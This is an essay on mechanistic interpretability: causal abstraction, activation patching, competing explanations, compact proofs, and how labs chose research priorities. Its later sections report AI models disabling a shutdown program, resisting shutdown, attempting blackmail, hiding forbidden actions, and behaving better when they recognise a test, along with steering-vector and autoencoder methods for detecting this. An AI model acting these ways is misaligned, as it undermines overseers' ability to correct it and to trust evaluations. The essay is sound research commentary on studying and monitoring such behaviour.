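By 2020, researchers could estimate a language model's pretraining loss before training it, though they understood almost nothing about how such models predicted the next word. Forecasts have improved since then without requiring better explanations. A formula can accurately predict how many coding problems a larger model will solve even if nobody knows how the model solves any of them.

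Induction heads, by contrast, can be explained but were not predicted. Their mechanism can be described in three steps, but nothing in the loss curve before the bump showed what was about to form, and researchers learned about the heads by looking inside trained models. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could explain the algorithm behind grokking in modular addition but not predict the jump. Even if people have to train a network to find out what it will be able to do, as Havlík argues, they may still be able to explain the ability afterwards.

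Addition in language models is also evidence that an ability can appear unexpectedly and still have a mechanism that researchers can find. It was among the first abilities to be called emergent, and its mechanisms are now among the most closely studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in GPT-J, which is about as large as the GPT-3 model that solved only 1% of three-digit additions. A model of that size can therefore have a usable representation of numbers, and solve most two-digit sums with it, even though only larger models do well on longer sums.

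## How to tell whether a proposed explanation is the right one

The helix and the bag of heuristics are different accounts of how GPT-J does arithmetic, and interventions supported both. If many short accounts fit the same network, finding one is weak evidence of how the network works. Researchers therefore need tests that a wrong explanation would fail.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. In symbols,

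τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that matches change i to the network. The map τ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. This condition is similar to Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining, except that it covers altered runs as well as ordinary ones.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives four digits and has to say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. A simple algorithm has two intermediate variables:

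- B₁ is true if the first two digits match.
- B₂ is true if the last two digits match.

The answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false.

The network's first layer has four neurons. The first two compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

so their sum is the gap p between the first two digits. The other two neurons give the gap q between the last two digits in the same way. The remaining layers compute

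y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network answers yes when y is 0. If exactly one gap is zero, y is 1% of the other gap. In all other cases it is 0.

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁, which is true when the first two numbers are equal. To test this, we first run the network on 5, 5, 2, 7. The gaps are 0 and 5, so y is 0.05 and the answer is no. We then run it on 1, 4, 6, 6, which gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, and paste these two values into the first run. The gaps become 3 and 5, y falls to 0, and the answer changes to yes. The algorithm predicts this change, because B₁ is false for 1, 4, 6, 6, and moving that value into the first run makes B₁ and B₂ both false.

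This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The same test would refute the claim that h₁ alone represents B₁, because h₁ is 0 in both runs and pasting it changes nothing. Researchers score a hypothesis by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The definition leaves open which translations τ are acceptable. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm that computes B₁ but never uses it, and works out the answer D directly from all four digits. If this algorithm is described with a new variable, "B₁ and D agree", it looks exactly like the first, because the new variable always equals B₂. But changing B₁ while holding the new variable fixed also changes D, and the change in D produces the whole effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) similarly points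 out that researchers cannot tell from agreement under interventions where in the network each variable is. Stricter definitions therefore require a separate group of activations for each variable.

### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Even strict definitions can allow many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

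A search for circuits in the network found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The next step was to interpret each circuit by reading its neurons as logic gates. This gave an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two formulas for Xor and using interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

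One neuron can have several readings. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes Or if every activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and And if only those above 1.5 do.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. A bigger network that distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1 had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

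However, an explanation of xor has to fit only four possible inputs, while an explanation of modular addition has to fit 12,769. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though with no clear further drop beyond four gates. This suggests that richer tasks leave fewer possible explanations, but nobody has shown that they leave only one. Looking for the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments either.

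Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation of a network is unique because it has to follow the structures the network actually uses. Even if they are right, researchers need tests that can identify that explanation.

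Finding too many explanations for a network is a problem, but it doesn't show that the network can't be explained. If thousands of short explanations all predicted what the network does under intervention, the irreducibility view would be wrong about that network. But this holds only if the tests are strict enough that an arbitrary network would fail them.

### When any algorithm fits any network

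Some widely used tests are not strict enough. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers look for it with distributed alignment search. This method converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates between two runs, and converts the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the conversion, called the alignment map, until the swaps have the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers usually allow only rotations or similar linear maps.

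*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, so passing the test is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof requires fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from its activations and, for every swap, choose activations that give the required answer. The map itself is then performing the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

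In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even on networks that could not do the task. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps between this algorithm and language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. On a version of the pair-matching task above, they exceeded 80% on an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing.

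Sutter and colleagues also found two ways to limit the problem. One is to test the maps on sentences with different names from those in the training sentences. The maps failed this test, so their perfect scores depended on memorised details. The other is to allow only linear maps, which were more informative. On a model with 410 million weights, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability and approached 100% only at the end. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and linear maps would miss these. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

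Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose one direction in its activations records the subject's gender, with −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another controls the verb, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb. Now suppose a researcher's map combines the two directions into a single coordinate at 45 degrees to both. "The man next to the counter" has the values (−2, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (2, −1). Swapping the combined coordinate from the second phrase into the first adds 2 to both values, giving (0, 1). The model now continues with "are", so gender appears to determine the verb.

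The paper calls this a parasite feature and found such features in real models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Success under intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right. The helix in GPT-J is less likely to have this problem, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations for each number rather than training it to change the answer.

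### Turning an explanation into a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is what one can prove with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. In these models, an attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates.

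One can prove how accurate such a model is by running it on all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no understanding. Someone who understands the mechanism can group inputs together and check far fewer cases. For example, attention takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must therefore also be right on sequences that mix them. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. The researchers wrote 102 such proof strategies, and compared how much computation each one needed with the accuracy it could guarantee:

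| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every input is run | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the model divides into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so a lower guarantee is due to the proof rather than the model. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on a number's size, and these gave higher guarantees for models where that was closer to the truth. The method therefore measures faithfulness as well as brevity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it.

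A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), extends the approach to MLPs and sets a target for full understanding. Suppose an MLP has 512 neurons, each token has 128 activations, and there are 10,000 possible inputs. Checking every input takes roughly 655 million operations (512 × 128 × 10,000). The target is to read the layer's behaviour from its weights and do only a little work per input, which would take about 76,000 operations (512 × 128 + 10,000).

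The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The models' attention depends on a product of four matrices, and a very simple approximation of the product is nearly exact. But when the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. For example, if 1,000 errors of up to 0.01 each are independent, they mostly cancel and typically total no more than about 0.3, but the worst case is 10. To exclude the worst case in the models, the researchers had to multiply out the matrices, which is much closer to running the computation than to explaining it.

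Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, this would be an example of partial irreducibility, because the main mechanism has a short description but only calculation can show that nothing else interferes with it. A proof has to meet a higher standard than most scientific explanations, though. In many sciences, "the errors are unrelated, so they mostly cancel" is a good explanation, although it guarantees nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the standard from the worst case to the typical case, and the Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, also hopes to do this.

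### Scoring explanations in bits

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a score that needs no proof. The total cost of an explanation is

length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does

Dennett's picture of black and white squares with flipped dots works the same way, with the flipped dots as the corrections. Since researchers know a network's weights exactly, Gauderis and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable level of error and then looking for the shortest explanation within that limit. They also want the explanation to reproduce each part it describes. Otherwise, an account that gets the right outputs by a different method would score just as well.

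One example is a small network that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection in the diagram counts as 16. Describing the network as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an intermediate step, an animal part and a colour part reduces this to 1,824, but the colour part still takes input from the intermediate step, which it does not need. Removing that connection shortens the description to 1,744 bits and shows that the network handles animals and colours separately.

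The numbers in this example are arbitrary, and a short description may still be unreadable. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for relating each part to concepts that people have, which they admit is subjective. They suggest a coding scheme that gives shorter codes to the kinds of parts people find easier to read, so that a failure to compress the network would indicate that it has no simpler readable description. In practice, a failed search is weaker evidence because it may have missed such a description.

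Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation without having to state it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task, since these variants should keep the original's explanation. They check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or those of the other network. The networks score near 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

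To check the method, Sun and Toneva programmed transformers with six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. With 100 variants of each, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against the counting ones. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 against one another and Pythia models scored 0.92, but the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. If the method is reliable, people could explain a large model by studying a small one that shares its mechanism. But for these language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to decide which parts did not matter, so any mistakes in those circuits would also affect the scores.

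### Accuracy against length

Researchers can use scores like these to measure much of what the three views disagree about. For a given capability, they can look for the most accurate explanation of each length and plot accuracy against length. Accuracy should include how well an explanation predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs, because many explanations predict the same ordinary outputs.

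An explanation's length should include its alignment map. A flexible map that matches an algorithm to a random network contains many numbers of its own, and counting them would show how long the explanation really is. Length in bits is not enough by itself, because a rule as short as Rule 30 can still take many operations to run. Gauderis and colleagues count bits, whereas Gross and colleagues count operations, which are the main concern of the irreducibility view.

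The three views predict different curves:

- If a capability is irreducible, accuracy stays near the level of a trivial guess until the explanation takes almost as much work to use as the network. Wolfram's pockets of reducibility would appear as better curves for a few particular questions.
- If it rests on a compact mechanism, accuracy rises steeply at short lengths and then levels off near the top. The remaining error is mostly noise, which takes many bits to describe and adds little. The modular addition network comes close to this, since ten directions were enough to solve the task.
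- If explanation comes in degrees, accuracy keeps rising with length, at a rate that differs between capabilities, and there is no natural place to stop. A bag of 1,000 equally useful rules would give a straight line, while a few common rules and many rare ones would give a curve that gradually flattens.

The proofs about models that find the largest of four numbers give a rough curve of this kind. Cutting the work from 140 trillion operations to 34 million lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, and cutting it by another factor of 16 lowers the accuracy by 25 points. Most of the accuracy can therefore be guaranteed with a tiny fraction of the work, as the compact view predicts, but the models have only one layer and the task is very simple.

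Any measured curve is a lower limit, because someone may find a better explanation of the same length, as happened with Othello-GPT's board. A flat curve therefore cannot establish that a capability is irreducible, though a steep one can refute it. To judge how much weight to give a flat curve, researchers could run the same search on networks like Sun and Toneva's, in which they planted a known algorithm. If the search misses that algorithm too, the flat curve is evidence of the search's limits and only weak evidence that the capability is irreducible.

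## What each view implies for interpretability research

Researchers have to choose projects long before anyone has measured how well short explanations can account for the capabilities they care about. The three views imply different choices of project, and they differ on how much confidence in a model's safety those projects could justify.

### If computation is irreducible

If nobody can predict what a model will do with much less work than running it takes, the obvious course is to run it. Researchers would test models in conditions as close as possible to real use, monitor them after release, and look for regularities across large numbers of runs, such as scaling laws or how often models of a given size break a rule.

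Testing gives statistical assurance. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 3/n of such cases. A thousand conversations without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but showing that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes about three million of them. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble the conversations the model will have in use. If they don't, running more tests of the same kind will not help.

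People can put testing first without believing in irreducibility. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but concedes that it had not yet come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because such tests will inevitably start to break down as the stakes rise.

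Some sceptics think the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This is a good reason to try, but not evidence that short explanations exist. Rule 30 is also closed and deterministic, and its rule fits on one line, yet no general shortcut is known for predicting its behaviour.

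Potts has a better argument against the complaint that interpretability never improves anything. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studies of how transformers represent word order helped make very long inputs possible. However, Wolfram could count both examples as pockets of reducibility, so they don't show which view is right.

### If compact mechanisms exist

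Someone who expects compact mechanisms everywhere will want to reverse-engineer the whole network. Cammarata proposes to do this by having AI agents run experiments on the network's own neurons and circuits, instead of first training a second network to extract features. He reports that his findings about neurons also hold in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. Using agents removes one practical obstacle, since people could never describe that many neurons by hand, but the resulting description is no shorter.

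A complete account of a model's mechanisms is attractive because it could rule out behaviour that no test has triggered. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they do not understand their models' mechanisms. Compact proofs give guarantees of this sort for one-layer models on a toy task, but nobody has such a guarantee for a large language model.

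Looking inside a model can reveal things that test scores miss, even when the account of how it works is far from complete. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for hacking. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of these models and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The models' lower scores on questions about hacking, taken alone, could easily have led someone to conclude that the knowledge was gone.

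The programme would fail if researchers had accurate descriptions of millions of neurons but still could not predict what a model would do on new inputs. It would also fail if the account needed so many exceptions that using it took as much work as running the model.

### Training networks to be readable

Developers could also train networks to be easier to understand. This provides the most direct test so far of Wolfram's trade-off, the claim that networks forced to be understandable would lose their abilities. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and kept nearly all the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

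They then chose a set of simple tasks and searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do each one, with everything outside that part fixed at its average activation. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two MLP neurons in the first layer detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. An attention head in a later layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

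Among models with the same total number of weights, the sparser ones had simpler circuits but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

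Wolfram was therefore right that there is a trade-off, but it was a matter of degree and became milder as the models grew. The experiment cannot show how severe it would be for harder abilities. Any programmer could write down a method for matching quotation marks, but nobody knows whether a sparse network could learn to prove new theorems and stay readable.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic looked for a sparse network hidden inside an ordinary one. Even if researchers knew every feature exactly, they would find connections between unrelated features, because the features' directions overlap in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku has many connections between features that were never active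 together in millions of tokens, and the researchers suspect these are interference.

To study such connections in a simple case, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether the effect helps. If researchers could identify interference accurately, they might be able to delete it and read the remaining weights much as they read a computer program, without sparse training. However, large models have many more layers than the transformer in this study.

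### If explanation comes in degrees

On the third view, researchers should start with a question, decide how accurate the answer has to be, and look for a description that reaches that accuracy with the least work. Sometimes they will not need to look inside the network.

In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for studying models from the top down. They compare AI models to brains and the weather, complex systems that people cannot reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can grasp. One of their examples is DeepMind's 2023 attempt to explain how its model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The attempt took a great deal of work, and the explanation held only partly when the researchers changed the questions' format.

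Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead. Researchers compare a model's activations on contrasting inputs, such as honest and dishonest statements, and use the difference to monitor the model or change its behaviour. They do not need to know what each neuron does, just as psychologists can study memory without tracing individual brain cells.

The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to explain a whole model, but a weaker one to trying to explain a single capability, because Chinchilla's size does not determine how long an explanation of its multiple-choice answers must be. Researchers can also combine the two directions of research. Kantamneni and Tegmark first found GPT-J's helix by looking for a pattern across whole layers, then traced the attention heads and MLPs that use it.

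*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned the question-first approach into a research programme. The team begins with a distant goal, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the goal that it can work on with current models, and tries the simplest methods first.

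In one of the team's cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The instructions warned that the model would be shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended their investigation. But the explanation may not apply to other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

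Another group of researchers studied what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of the model it came from, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The original model was also decent at backtracking if someone supplied the word "Wait". The researchers therefore built a hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This explains the capability at a very coarse level, since it identifies what the extra training added but not how the model backtracks or what determines when it does.

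Explanations of this kind give assurance only about one model in one type of situation. The approach fails when success on the proxy task no longer indicates progress towards the real goal. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to open admissions in a model's reasoning could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep looking for such weaknesses, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's statement, objects that the statement does not say who should do this, when or how. The statement also does not explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal.

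### Why two laboratories changed course

The DeepMind team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little from the first half of that year, because nobody knew what a slightly better score was useful for. The team learned more when it used the autoencoders for specific tasks. The autoencoders helped researchers find hypotheses that nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods worked better.

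The team gives several reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach:

- Autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- Models now work over many steps, with random sampling and outside tools, which makes the computation much longer and more complicated.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate (self-repair), so the experiment does not show clearly what the disabled part did.
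- Nobody has found a way to make inherently interpretable models cheap enough for the most capable systems.

None of these is evidence that the computation has no shorter description. Errors and self-repair are problems with the tools, the cost of interpretable models is financial, and a long computation can still consist of simple steps. The team does not rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and investment. It also favours research that would produce useful results within two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is likely enough to arrive in that time.

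A footnote is more relevant to the dispute about irreducibility. The team thinks that a network has some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of its behavior, but that its performance also depends on a long tail of obscure and increasingly messy rules of thumb. The team's successes came from the readable part, and researchers have made little progress on the rest. This is almost exactly the third view. It is supported by the observation that larger autoencoders pick up real concepts that were previously part of the error, so the tail is not just noise. But the team adds that its decision to change course did not depend on this belief.

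According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead", for both technical and practical reasons. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he does not expect interpretability to provide robust guarantees because of the "complexities and messiness" of models. If Nanda is right, researchers can't expect to certify a model by studying its internals, but they can still hope to explain many of its capabilities.

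Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction.

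Most of the reasons are about urgency. Claude and other AI models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Developers also worry that a model's output will reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

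Anthropic's search for more abstract descriptions suggests that it has not concluded its models are irreducible, because such descriptions are useful only if short, predictive ones exist. The company also changed direction in a year when evidence for readable neurons was growing, some of it from its own fellowship programme. Both laboratories' decisions are therefore better evidence about effort and urgency than about whether networks have compact mechanisms. They do count against a strong form of the compact view, which holds that full decomposition would by now take little enough effort to compete with simpler methods.

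The decisions may also be mistaken. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

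### Does a model know that it is being tested?

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it will misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging its work. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests.

Someone who believes in irreducibility would treat this as a question about behaviour and ask whether the model acts differently in tests and in real use. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with the Jacobian lens, Sonnet 4.5 made no blackmail attempts in 180 runs, which puts its rate below 1.7% by the 3/n rule. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fictional", the rate rose to about 7%. The usual statistics were correct for situations that the model recognised as tests, but they are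 misleading about real use.

The remedy would be to use tests that the model cannot tell from real use, and to check what it does after release. Such tests are difficult to make because models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most of the easy methods. Even if researchers found that a model behaved differently in tests and in real use, they would not know whether this was because it recognised the test or because the two differed in some other way.

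Someone looking for compact mechanisms would want to trace the whole chain, from the clues that lead the model to conclude that it is in a test, to where it represents that conclusion, to the later parts of the model that use it. Researchers could then set the representation to "not a test" and check whether the clues still affect the behaviour by another route. The Jacobian lens experiment covers the middle of this chain. Nobody has published a complete account of the rest for a model of this size, and self-repair would make it hard to show that no other route exists. It is also uncertain whether the model represents "this is a test" or only "this is fiction".

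Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 was closer to the third approach. Researchers already knew from the model's written reasoning that it often recognised tests. To find out whether this changed its behaviour, they recorded its activations h on two prompts, one describing a test and one describing a conversation with a real user, and took the difference:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted a multiple of this "steering vector" from the model's activations while it took the tests:

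h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%. Nanda points out that this very simple method did better than more complex ones, including sparse autoencoders, in which the field had invested years of work.

The result does not depend on knowing how the model recognises tests, but it does depend on what the vector contains. If v also included something related to good behaviour, subtracting it could have caused misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. The Jacobian lens experiment makes it somewhat less likely, because it removed the idea of a test by a different method and also produced misbehaviour. However, several other steering vectors stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, so getting a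 model to stop talking about tests is not enough to show that it takes the situation to be real.

Researchers need to read a model's activations to detect what it does not say. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but did not say so.

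This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code or add plausible details that do not affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the audit with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and these agents did better than agents without it.

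For Sonnet 4.5, the low-effort methods showed that the original score of zero was misleading, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the researchers had only partly removed its awareness of the tests. The adequate method that takes the least effort can also change from one model to the next. Reading a model's reasoning takes almost no effort, but it will work less often if models keep getting better at thinking without writing anything down.
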